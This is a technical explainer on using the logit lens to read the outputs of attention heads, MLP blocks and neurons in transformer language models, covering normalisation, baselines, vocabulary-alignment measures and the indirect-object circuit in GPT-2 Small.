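# Reading attention heads and MLP layers with the logit lens: what it shows and what it misses

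## The residual stream and the origin of the logit lens

The logit lens is a technique for inspecting a language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting one small piece at a time. It takes a vector from the middle of the model's computation, multiplies it by the matrix that the model uses at the end to score possible next pieces of text, and lists the pieces with the highest scores. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, applying it to the model's state after each whole layer. Researchers now also apply it to much smaller parts of a model, down to single neurons. How much we can learn about what a part does from the pieces of text its output favours depends on what the parts are and how their outputs combine.

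### The parts of a transformer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, gives the example of "antidisestablishmentarianism", which splits into five tokens. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all tokens it can handle. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, the model outputs one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token, with higher logits giving higher probabilities. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

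Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every later part of the model adds its output. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest GPT-2 model, this vector has 768 entries. The model has 12 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block.

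An attention block consists of attention heads working in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 Small. Heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another. For the current position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, and these weights sum to one. It also computes a short "value" vector at each of these positions, as a linear function of the residual stream there. The head then takes the weighted average of the value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix to bring it back to 768 entries, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

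An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron; many papers say "feed-forward network") works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by an input matrix to get a longer list of numbers (3,072 in GPT-2 Small), then passes each number through a non-linear function. Each result is the activation of one MLP neuron. Each neuron also has its own row in the block's output matrix, called the neuron output vector. The block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. The activations change with the text, but the vectors are fixed after training. Many newer models use a gated design, in which the activation is a product of two terms, but the output is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors.

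Heads, MLP blocks and neurons all count as components, since each adds something to the residual stream. Interpretability researchers commonly say that a component "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, which refers only to the matrix multiplications just described.

After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into logits in two steps. The first, the final normalisation, brings the residual stream to a standard size. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Llama 2 and other later models use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that skips the subtraction. The model then multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its column with the normalised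 vector, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

### The final vector as a sum

Each component only adds to the residual stream, so it can cancel earlier content only by adding its negative. The final residual stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and every component's output. In GPT-2 Small, this sum has 157 vectors at each position: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs, leaving aside some constant bias terms. The MLP outputs can be split further into contributions from 36,864 neurons without changing the total.

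Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, accordingly write a model's logits as

logits = (embedding × W_U) + Σ (head output × W_U) + Σ (MLP output × W_U)

with the sums running over all heads and all MLP blocks. Each term is a full list of scores, one per vocabulary token, and anyone can inspect it separately. The tokens that a component's term raises or lowers most are its component reading.

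The formula leaves out the final normalisation, which would break the split into separate terms because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole vector. The usual remedy is to measure this standard deviation once, on the complete residual stream, and divide every term by that fixed value. The split is then exact for the text in question.

An invented example shows what "exact" means here. The model has a residual stream with two entries and one head followed by one MLP block, with no normalisation. The embedding is (1, 0), the head adds (0, 2), and the MLP block adds (1, −1), so the final vector is (2, 1). If the column of W_U for the token "Paris" is (1, 3), the logit for "Paris" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Taking the dot product of each component's vector with the same column gives 1 for the embedding, 6 for the head and −2 for the MLP block, which also sum to 5.

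Suppose we delete the head. Subtracting its 6 would predict a logit of −1. But the MLP block computes its output from the residual stream, and without the head its input changes from (1, 2) to (1, 0). If the block adds (1, 0) on this new input, the final vector is (2, 0) and the logit is 2, so removing the head lowers the logit by 3, not 6. The sum correctly recorded what each output added to the logit, given that all the other outputs stayed the same. In a real model they change, because everything a head adds is part of the input to every later layer. An exact split of the logit therefore doesn't show which component caused what. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a recent survey of the field's methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), accordingly classes the evidence from such projections as correlational and reserves "strong" causal evidence for methods that intervene on the model.

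### The 2020 post

nostalgebraist's post did not split the sum at all. It concerned the running total, the residual stream as it stands after each layer, and most of its illustrations came from the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 entries. GPT-2 uses a single matrix for both ends of the computation: it looks up input tokens in that matrix and multiplies by the matrix's transpose to get the logits. Vectors at the very beginning and at the very end of the model therefore have a plain translation into tokens. nostalgebraist tried the same translation on the vectors in between, normalising the output of, say, the 12th or the 33rd layer and multiplying it by the transposed matrix as though the model ended there.

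The results were mostly legible. On a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the top-scoring token at successive layers moved from loose guesses to the model's actual prediction. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate layer favoured "oreceptor", and later layers settled on "oregressive". Because the top token shows only part of each distribution, nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the model's final prediction at each layer, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one, which measures how much the two differ. By these measures, the distributions approached the final output gradually and often came close to it well before the last layer, although the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense.

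It is not obvious that this should work. A model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer. It would lose no information, yet the unembedding matrix would produce gibberish at every layer except the last. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why trained transformers keep to a shared basis, meaning that a given direction in the residual stream represents roughly the same thing from layer to layer.

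One reason is the residual connections. Each block computes x + f(x), where x is its input and f is the function learned in training. Leaving x unchanged is the easy default, and nothing in training favors a change of coordinates unless it brings some benefit.

The other is weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones with the same total. One step of size 4 adds 16 to the penalty, while four steps of size 1 add only 4. Training with this penalty should favour models that convert input into output gradually, over as many layers as possible, and their intermediate states should resemble rough versions of the final one.

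Both are plausibility arguments, and they do not explain one observation that nostalgebraist pointed out. If change were gradual, the early layers should resemble the input token and the late ones the output, with a slow crossover in the middle. In the plots, however, the resemblance to the input fell away right after the first layer. An addendum, prompted by readers' comments, qualified this. Kullback–Leibler divergence is not a true distance, and the jump was far smaller when nostalgebraist measured it from the input's side. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

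In the post, nostalgebraist wrote that the method shows "some of what is going on, not all of it", and chose the word "lens" because it is one way of extracting information among others. In particular, nostalgebraist expected the vectors to hold further information that no list of token scores would reveal.

### From layers to components

As nostalgebraist noted at the outset, reading the running total shows the state of the prediction after each step, but not how the step changed it. If "Paris" climbs from rank 300 to rank 2 between two layers, some head or MLP block in between presumably contributed, but applying the lens to whole layers cannot identify which one. In a note added to the post on 17 May 2021, nostalgebraist announced a new code notebook that addressed this by examining the separate contributions of the attention and MLP sub-blocks within each layer. The notebook also extended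 the lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo and CTRL, and tried a variant of the decoding step that made some of these models much easier to interpret.

The step from blocks to single heads needed one more piece of algebra. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, supplied it that December, as part of an effort at the AI company Anthropic to reverse-engineer very small transformers. Standard descriptions of attention do not present a block's output as a sum over heads. They join the heads' averaged value vectors, r₁, r₂ and so on, end to end into one long vector and multiply that by one large output matrix, W_O, which is efficient on a computer but hides the structure. Elhage and colleagues cut W_O into blocks, one for each head, and noted that

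W_O [r₁; r₂; …] = W_O¹ r₁ + W_O² r₂ + …

The two sides are equal by the rules of matrix multiplication. In GPT-2 Small, each r has 64 entries, the joined vector has 768, and each head's block of W_O turns that head's 64 entries into a vector of 768. Each head therefore adds its own output to the residual stream, independently of the other heads in its layer.

Elhage and colleagues discussed the logit lens and drew a different lesson from the same linear structure. They saw the residual stream as only the total of what many heads and neurons have added, not as the fundamental thing to study, so they thought it natural to work out how each addition connects to the logits. For neurons, multiplying an MLP block's output matrix by the unembedding matrix gives the amount by which one unit of each neuron's activation raises or lowers each token's logit. For the last MLP block, this is the neuron's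 whole effect apart from normalisation, since no later block receives its output.

Their paper also clarifies what a "shared basis" can mean. If one rotated the entire residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. The individual entries of the vector therefore carry no meaning by themselves. A component's output is interpreted by its direction relative to the columns of W_U, which the rotation preserves. To simplify the analysis, Elhage and colleagues used models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and ignored normalisation and biases in the algebra. They remarked that much of the mathematics was explicit or implicit in earlier work. Their contribution was to make the additive view the starting point for analysing a model.

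That view has lasted, in large part because component readings are so easy to produce. A single run of the model on a text produces every component's output, and one further matrix multiplication turns each output into token scores. A neuron's output vector can be read directly from the weights, without running the model. The method needs no training, whereas a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal vectors, needs both training and labelled examples. The hardware demands are also modest. The software package described in *Large autoregressive language modeling helpers*, which includes a plotting function for the logit lens, can load a 2.7-billion-parameter model in an ordinary online notebook with about 12 gigabytes of memory and return the output of any chosen block.

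Much of circuit analysis, the search for the small set of components that together produce a given behaviour, builds on these readings. Zhang and colleagues describe the projection of head outputs as instrumental in identifying what particular heads do. Nanda's two favourite techniques are direct logit attribution and activation patching. Direct logit attribution measures how much a component's output adds to one chosen logit or to the difference between two. Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value from a run on a different text and recomputes everything after it. Patching tests causes, but it normally takes a fresh run of the model for every component tested. Testing just the heads of GPT-2 Small takes 144 runs, and a larger model needs many more. A reading that takes little computation can reduce the number of components to patch, which avoids most of those runs.

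## Turning one component's output into token scores

Reading a component means converting its output vector into either a ranking of the vocabulary or a single number for a chosen pair of tokens. The arithmetic takes a few lines of code, but it requires choices about scale, constant terms and baselines. A poor choice can make a large contribution look small or make noise look meaningful.

### From output vector to scores

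To explain a prediction, we need the component's output at the last position of the text, because the model computes the next token's logits from the residual stream at that position alone. What a head writes at an earlier position can affect this prediction only if a head in a later layer moves it to the last position.

The starting point is the vector c that the component adds to the residual stream, which for a neuron includes the activation. The steps are the same for heads, MLP blocks and neurons:

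1. In a model with LayerNorm, subtract the mean of c's entries from each entry. Models with RMSNorm skip this step.
2. Multiply each entry by the matching entry of γ, the learned scale of the final normalisation.
3. Divide by σ, the standard deviation of the complete final residual stream at that position (in RMSNorm models, its root mean square).
4. Multiply by W_U to get one score per token.
5. Sort the scores, or subtract the score of one chosen token from that of another.

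In one line, with u_t for the column of W_U that belongs to token t and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication:

score(t) = [(c − mean(c)) ⊙ γ / σ] · u_t

For a logit difference between tokens a and b, u_a − u_b replaces u_t. Every component uses the same σ, fixed at its value from the actual run. Researchers call this freezing the norm.

The sorted list depends only on the direction of c, because doubling c doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged. It shows which tokens' columns the vector resembles, but not how much the vector mattered. Direct logit attribution is the score itself, or the difference between two scores, so it also depends on the length of c. A list read from a neuron's weights alone leaves out the activation and σ. If the activation is negative, as it often is in gated models, the neuron lowers the scores of the tokens at the top of its list and raises those at the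 bottom.

Zhang and colleagues write the general form of the projection as softmax(c × W_U), which turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax keeps the tokens in the same order, but the probabilities are not contributions, because they don't add up across components to the model's probabilities the way logits add up to the model's logits.

Nguyễn (2024), in *Logit Prisms*, applied the procedure at each level to gemma-2b, a small Google model with 18 layers. On a prompt asking for the capital city of France, some of the largest contributions to the candidate cities' logits came from the embedding, which raised them strongly, and the next attention block, which lowered them equally strongly. Nguyễn suspected that this was a side effect of gemma-2b's using the same vectors for input and output, which makes every input token "predict" itself until a later component cancels the effect. The attention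 block in layer 15 set Paris apart from other capitals, mostly through head 6 attending to "France". Nguyễn could split the head's score by source token, just as the logit splits by component, because a head's output is a weighted sum over positions.

Given the prompt "7+2=", the MLP block in layer 16 favoured "9" by a wide margin. Nguyễn split the block's output into contributions from its 16,384 neurons, most of which were inactive. One neuron separated odd digits from even ones, another raised the score of "7", and a third lowered it. None of them strongly favoured "9" on its own, but "9" had the highest total when their scores were added together.

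### Constant shifts and biases

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every term in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. A component that raises all logits by 5 therefore has no effect on the prediction. If another component raises "Paris" by 3.0 and the average token by 2.9, its raw score for "Paris" greatly overstates its effect. Subtracting the component's average score over the vocabulary corrects this. Subtracting the average column of W_U from every column beforehand gives the same result. A logit difference doesn't need this correction, because the shared part cancels.

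The `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module in TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, centres W_U in this way and makes several other changes that simplify the arithmetic without altering the model's predictions. It merges γ into the matrix that follows. For LayerNorm models, it also removes the mean from every weight that writes to the residual stream, since each later LayerNorm would subtract it anyway. With these processed weights, steps 1 and 2 are unnecessary, and a component's scores are c / σ multiplied by the adjusted W_U.

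Biases need a decision about ownership. Many models add a fixed bias to each head's value vectors. The attention weights sum to one, so this bias puts the same vector into the head's output on every text, wherever the head attends. Left in place, it can colour the token list of a head that is doing nothing in particular. TransformerLens moves all the value biases into one bias for the whole layer:

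new output bias = old output bias + Σ (value bias of head × W_O block of head)

The final LayerNorm also has an offset, β, which adds a fixed score to each token, given by β × W_U, and belongs to no component. Code that passes each component's output through the complete final LayerNorm adds this offset to every reading, so the sum of GPT-2 Small's 157 terms would contain it 157 times. The offset also favours common tokens. The LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a correlation of 0.656 between the offset's token scores and the logarithm of token frequency. Removing the offset moved the logit lens's median rank for the model's own prediction at layer 0 from 43 to 910.

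### A worked example

An invented model has a residual stream of three entries, RMSNorm with every learned scale equal to 1, and a vocabulary of three tokens. The columns of W_U are (1, 0, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1, 0) for "Rome" and (−1, −1, 0) for "the". They sum to zero, so W_U is already centred. We ignore the embedding. Head A writes (2, 2, 0) and head B writes (0, 0, 3). A later MLP block responds only to the third entry, which B fills, and writes (1, −1, 0).

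The final residual stream is (3, 1, 3). Its root mean square is √((9 + 1 + 9) / 3), about 2.52, and this is the frozen scale for every component.

| Component | Writes | Paris | Rome | the | Paris minus Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (2, 2, 0) | 0.79 | 0.79 | −1.59 | 0 |
| Head B | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP block | (1, −1, 0) | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Sum | (3, 1, 3) | 1.19 | 0.40 | −1.59 | 0.79 |

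(Rounding accounts for the apparent mismatch between 0.40 + 0.40 and 0.79.)

Head A contributes the most to the logit for "Paris" but nothing to the choice between the cities, so it would rank first in an attribution of the raw logit and joint last in an attribution of the logit difference. The relevant ranking depends on the question. Head A explains why the model names a city instead of continuing with "the", and the MLP block explains why that city is Paris.

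Head B's token scores are all zero, because every token's column has a zero third entry. But without B, the MLP block has no input to respond to and writes nothing, so the final stream is (2, 2, 0) and Paris and Rome score the same. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) splits a head's influence on the logits into a direct term and a second term for everything that later layers compute from its output, and token scores capture only the direct term.

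The example also shows why every component's output should be divided by the same scale. If we instead divide each output by its own root mean square, as if it were a complete residual stream, we divide A by 1.63 and the MLP block by 0.82, and both score 1.22 for "Paris". But A actually added 0.79 to that logit, twice the MLP block's 0.40. Each component's ranking of tokens is still correct, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order.

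### What the frozen scale leaves out

Freezing σ makes the contributions add up, but σ depends on every component. If we delete B and keep the MLP block's output as it was, the stream becomes (3, 1, 0), its root mean square falls to 1.83, and the gap between Paris and Rome grows from 0.79 to 1.10. B was shrinking all the logits by making the stream longer, and freezing σ leaves this effect out.

Real models contain neurons that work this way. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons", a small group in the last MLP block with unusually long output vectors and almost no direct effect on the logits. They broke W_U down by singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions in the residual stream and the factor by which W_U stretches a vector along each one. In GPT-2 Small, these factors drop to nearly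 zero after about the 755th of 768 directions, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the remaining directions. This changes the length of the residual stream vector, and with it the model's confidence, but hardly changes which token scores highest.

To measure how much a frozen scale misses, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average and recorded the change in the model's loss (its prediction error) over 25,600 tokens, once with σ free to change and once with σ held constant. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some of those six cases, the change in loss with σ constant was only a small fraction of the change with σ free.

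For attention heads the discrepancy is more general. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared direct logit attribution with the effect of subtracting a head's output c from the final stream r and normalising again:

effect(c) = LN(r) × W_U − LN(r − c) × W_U

Here LN is the final LayerNorm. Later components keep their original outputs, so any difference from direct logit attribution comes from the normalisation alone. Baroni and colleagues computed both quantities for every head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. The average absolute difference was 49% of the average absolute effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

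Despite an error of that size, the frozen scores are useful for dividing up the logit, because they sum to it, though they predict the effects of subtraction poorly. Measuring those effects requires subtracting one output at a time and recomputing the scale. In the worked example, this gives effects on the "Paris" logit of 0.67 for A, −0.45 for B and 0.35 for the MLP block, which sum to 0.57 rather than the full logit of 1.19.

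The 49% may also overstate the problem for the usual applications. Baroni and colleagues measured one token's logit, but a change of scale can shift many logits by a similar amount, which has little effect on probabilities. Stolfo and colleagues measured the loss, which doesn't change when all logits shift equally, and found no significant discrepancy for ordinary neurons. The two results are compatible, since single neurons also add much less to the stream than whole heads do. A change of scale multiplies the difference between two tokens' logits by a single factor. This can considerably alter the size of an effect, but if a component contributes nothing itself, the change of scale cannot reverse which token is ahead.

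Baroni and colleagues also built models without this problem. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a constant, its average over a batch of text, and fine-tuned the model. Removing every LayerNorm at once irreparably damaged the model, so they removed them one at a time, starting with those before the MLP blocks and ending with the final one, and fine-tuned between removals so that the model's performance could recover. An extra training penalty kept the length of the residual stream similar across positions. Fine-tuning took 300 steps for GPT-2 Small and 800 for GPT-2 XL.

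In the resulting version of GPT-2 Small, direct logit attribution had an error of exactly 0%. This follows because dividing by a constant is linear. A control model that received the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms had an error of 58%, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the improvement.

The models performed slightly worse without LayerNorm. On a filtered version of the Pile, a large collection of text, their loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model of the same size. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm did far worse on average because it made extreme errors on a very small number of sequences. All the altered models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, three neurons that normally regulate confidence no longer had any effect, as expected if they act through σ.

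An attribution that is exact in an altered model may not be exact in the original. Baroni and colleagues describe the two models' internals as similar but advise caution in using one as a stand-in for the other. Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, which suggests that the approximation's errors come mainly from other non-linear parts of the model.

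### Models that normalise outputs before adding them

GPT-2 adds each block's output to the residual stream as it is. Some newer models, including Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, first pass the output of each attention or MLP block through a normalisation of its own. The vector that reaches the stream is then no longer the sum that comes out of W_O or the MLP's output matrix, and a reading of one head or neuron needs an extra step before the usual ones:

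c′ = c ⊙ γ_out / s_out

Here γ_out is the learned scale of the block's output normalisation, and s_out is the root mean square of the block's whole output, held fixed at its value from the actual run. The vector c′ then replaces c in the scoring formula.

If heads A and B of the worked example were each alone in their blocks, and the invented model normalised outputs in this way, A would add (1.22, 1.22, 0) to the stream and the MLP block would add (1.22, −1.22, 0). A and the MLP block would then contribute equally to "Paris". Dividing by a component's own scale is a mistake in GPT-2, but here it is part of the model's computation, though only for whole blocks. Heads in the same block share s_out, so a head with a larger output shrinks the contributions of the others. The normalisation also matters when we read a neuron from its weights alone. Dividing by s_out does not change the order of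 the tokens, but γ_out scales some entries of the vector more than others and can reorder the list.

### Measures of alignment with the vocabulary

Comparing thousands of components requires a number for how closely each vector matches the vocabulary, rather than a list to read. The simplest is the cosine between the vector and a token's column, which is their dot product divided by both lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In the worked example, head A and the MLP block each have a cosine of 0.71 with "Paris". Like normalising each output separately, the cosine ignores the size of a component's output. The lowest-scoring tokens can be more informative than the highest-scoring ones. Head A's cosine with "the" is −1, so "suppresses 'the'" describes the head better than "promotes cities".

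Cosines and logits may rank tokens differently, because a logit also scales with the length of the token's column. Glitch tokens, which hardly occurred in training, can have columns of extreme length. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) had to exclude these tokens from a search for interpretable directions because the search kept moving toward them.

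Token rank is the position of a chosen token in the sorted list. It is easy to understand and can be compared across models whose logits have different sizes, but it doesn't show the gaps between scores. A token at rank 1 may lead the next by a wide margin or by almost nothing, and when most scores are close together, a tiny change in a token's score can move it thousands of places.

Other measures describe the whole set of scores. Stolfo and colleagues found the entropy neurons by computing how much the cosine between a neuron's output vector and each token's unembedding column varies across tokens. A low variance means that the neuron affects all tokens nearly alike, so it has little direct effect on the prediction however long its vector is.

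Kurtosis measures how far a few extreme scores stand out from the rest:

kurtosis = average of (z − μ)⁴ / s⁴

where z runs over the scores of all tokens, μ is their mean and s their standard deviation. Scores that follow a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3. Consider a neuron that adds 1 to the logits of 50 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 and leaves the others alone. Its kurtosis is about 998. If it adds 1 to half the vocabulary instead, its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value.

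*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) combines kurtosis with skew, which shows whether the extreme scores lie above or below the mean. Neurons with high kurtosis and positive skew raise the scores of a small set of tokens, such as numbers that could be years, while neurons with high kurtosis and negative skew lower the scores of such a set. A third type splits the vocabulary into two large groups, such as tokens that begin with a space and tokens that do not. These neurons can be found by their high variance, but a search by kurtosis alone would miss them.

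A high kurtosis suggests that a neuron stands for one coherent concept but doesn't prove it. Avrahamy and colleagues compared neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts with randomly sampled neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% of those in OLMo-7B. Kurtosis also rose sharply early in the training of a later OLMo model, so it reflects something the model learned. But the concept neurons were already known to be interpretable, partly because of their token lists, and a neuron that favours a few unrelated tokens would also have a high kurtosis.

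### Frequent tokens

Words such as "the" and "and" can appear at the top of a component's token list whatever the component does. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, found a similar pattern in text embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise a passage. When they projected embeddings from the final layer of three language models through W_U, the highest-scoring tokens tended to be frequent ones with little connection to the passage.

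To find the cause, Wu and colleagues estimated token frequencies from a public corpus and built the vector whose logits best match the logarithms of those frequencies. They then deleted its component along one singular direction of W_U at a time. The logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed most for the directions that W_U stretches most and those it stretches least. Filtering out both groups improved the embeddings' performance on a standard set of tasks by up to 14.1%.

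These were summaries of whole passages, so the result doesn't directly apply to heads and neurons. When reading a single component's output, deleting the directions W_U stretches least would usually change little, because W_U already turns them into very small scores. The directions it stretches most are more likely to cause problems.

A more direct correction uses the frequencies themselves. Let f be the vector of log frequencies for all tokens, with its mean subtracted, and z the component's scores. The corrected scores are

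z′ = z − (z · f / ‖f‖²) f

where ‖f‖ is the length of f. This removes the part of the reading that merely follows frequency. Stolfo and colleagues used equivalent algebra to hold the frequency direction constant while they changed a neuron's activation.

The correction can also hide a component's real function. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that act mainly along f. One of them, in Pythia 410M, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This brings the output closer to the actual token frequencies, because the model otherwise tends to predict common tokens too often. The correction would remove the neuron's main effect from its list, so checking the scores both before and after is safer.

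Whether frequent tokens dominate a reading can depend on the lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that they dominate early-layer predictions under the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained map for each layer. With the plain logit lens, most of the top early-layer tokens fell outside the 1,000 most frequent, probably because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of such tokens. A list of obscure tokens may therefore be no more informative than a list of commas, and the right comparison is with what the same lens produces from a meaningless vector.

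### Random baselines and blind labels

A component's output will match some tokens in the vocabulary by chance. In a space of 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any given unembedding column typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 columns, so the best match would have a cosine of about 0.15 even if the columns pointed in unrelated directions. A top cosine of 0.15 in this model is therefore not evidence of a meaningful match between the output and a token.

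In practice, tokens with similar uses tend to have similar columns, so the token that leads a random vector's list may be followed by related ones. The list can then look as coherent as a real component's. Some directions also affect the scores far more than others. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, computed the singular values of W_U in three models. The largest was 1.9 times the second largest in GPT-OSS-120B, 3.8 times in Gemma-2-2B and 5.9 times in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In GPT-OSS-120B, the tokens that score highest along the leading direction include punctuation, "and", "the" and "to". In Gemma-2-2B, they are English words spelled with the long s, as in old printed books. Miyashita did not test random vectors, but these ratios imply that many would produce lists tilted towards such tokens.

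Miyashita also scored the coherence of a token list by the average cosine similarity between its tokens' columns. A cluster of old spellings in Gemma-2-2B scored 0.88, and a cluster in Qwen2.5-1.5B whose tokens share only the Korean script scored 0.64. Tokens can therefore score high without sharing a meaning.

A baseline for component readings repeats the whole procedure on vectors with no learned relation to W_U. The simplest choice is random vectors of the same length. A stricter baseline applies one random rotation to all the output vectors in a layer, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them and breaks only their alignment with the vocabulary. Comparing a neuron with others from the same layer, as Avrahamy and colleagues did, is stricter still because it tests whether the neuron stands out among trained neurons, not just from noise.

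Deciding what a list has in common is another place where errors enter. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* partly avoids human judgement by running several hundred automatic tests, each for a property such as "contains a digit" or "is all capitals". Applied to a neuron's token scores, a test measures how much of their variance the property accounts for:

1 − [β × (variance among tokens with the property) + (1 − β) × (variance among the rest)] / (total variance)

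where β is the share of tokens with the property. A result of 1 means that the property accounts for the scores completely. With hundreds of properties to try, however, some will fit fairly well by luck, and running the same tests on random vectors shows how well.

Many patterns are too loose for automatic tests, so a person has to label the token lists. A labeller who knows that twenty tokens come from a suspected "geography head" will probably find geography in them. In blind labelling, a colleague removes this hint by mixing lists from real components with lists from random vectors and hiding which is which. The labeller then describes each list or marks it as having no pattern. The false-alarm rate is the proportion of random lists that receive a confident description, and the labels for real lists are evidence only to the extent that real lists receive confident descriptions more often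 than random ones.

Language models now do much of this labelling, and their labels need the same control. Avrahamy and colleagues had a model describe directions extracted from neurons' input weights, using each direction's top tokens and the texts that matched it best. The model then wrote 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that didn't. A description passed if the neuron activated significantly more strongly on the fitting texts, at the 5% level. Between 46% and 71% passed, depending on the model and layer. The chance baseline was 17% to 25%, far above the 5% significance threshold. In Gemma 2, Avrahamy and colleagues also tried a simpler method that repeatedly took the top tokens from the projection of a neuron's weights and masked them before looking for more, but it did no better than chance.

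## What attention heads write

The scoring steps are the same for every component, but for an attention head researchers can project either the vector it wrote on a particular text or its weights, which show what it would write for any token it attends to. Some heads do one job clearly enough that both methods give the same answer. For others, a list of tokens can't express what the head writes.

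### Output readings and weight readings

A head's weights form two circuits. The QK circuit determines how strongly the head attends to each position, and the OV circuit determines what it writes when it attends to a given position. The OV circuit is one matrix, W_OV, the product of the head's value matrix and its block of W_O. In GPT-2 Small this matrix is 768 by 768, but the head's output is computed from a value vector with 64 entries, so the head can write in at most 64 independent directions.

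Leaving biases aside, the head's token scores at the current position are

scores = (1 / σ) × Σ aⱼ (W_U · W_OV · xⱼ)

where aⱼ is the attention weight on position j, xⱼ is the normalised residual stream that the head receives there, and σ is the frozen scale of the final normalisation. (Vectors stand on the right in this notation, so W_U has one row per token instead of one column.) An output reading evaluates the whole sum on a real text. A weight reading drops the attention weights and replaces xⱼ with the embedding of a token, for every token at once:

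W_U · W_OV · W_E

For GPT-2 Small, this gives a table with 50,257 rows and 50,257 columns, or about 2.5 billion scores. The column for "Monday" shows how much the head would raise or lower each token's score if it attended only to "Monday". A head that copies has high scores on the diagonal, where the attended token and the output token are the same. A head that suppresses repetition has very low scores there, and a head that continues sequences has a high score for "Tuesday" in the column for "Monday".

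Only heads in the first layer receive raw embeddings. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong et al., 2023) therefore passes each embedding through the first MLP block before multiplying it by W_OV, and calls the result the effective OV circuit. The main studies of GPT-2's heads make similar adjustments.

An output reading shows what the head actually wrote, because it includes the attention pattern and whatever earlier layers have moved to the attended position. But it covers only the texts run through the model, and a head that is inactive on those texts will appear to write nothing. A weight reading covers the whole vocabulary without any prompts, but it cannot show whether the head ever attends to a given token. It also assumes that the attended position holds information about that token alone, so it misses anything the head passes on that earlier layers computed, such as the location of a repeated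 word.

Both readings can be illegible. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the OV circuit as the opaque half of a head. Anyone can plot and read an attention pattern, but a value vector is dense, and its entries may not correspond to anything a person could name. Projecting onto the vocabulary makes the head's output legible only when the head writes in directions that W_U turns into distinctive scores.

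### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known readable heads come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small completes one type of sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the main competitor is "John", the subject. Across 100,000 prompts generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the subject's name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

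To find the heads that act on the output, they replaced one head's output at the last position with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and held all the other heads at their original values. Later MLP blocks could still respond, so this "direct" effect is somewhat broader than direct logit attribution. Of the five heads that stood out, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, counting from zero) raised the correct name relative to the wrong one, while 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it.

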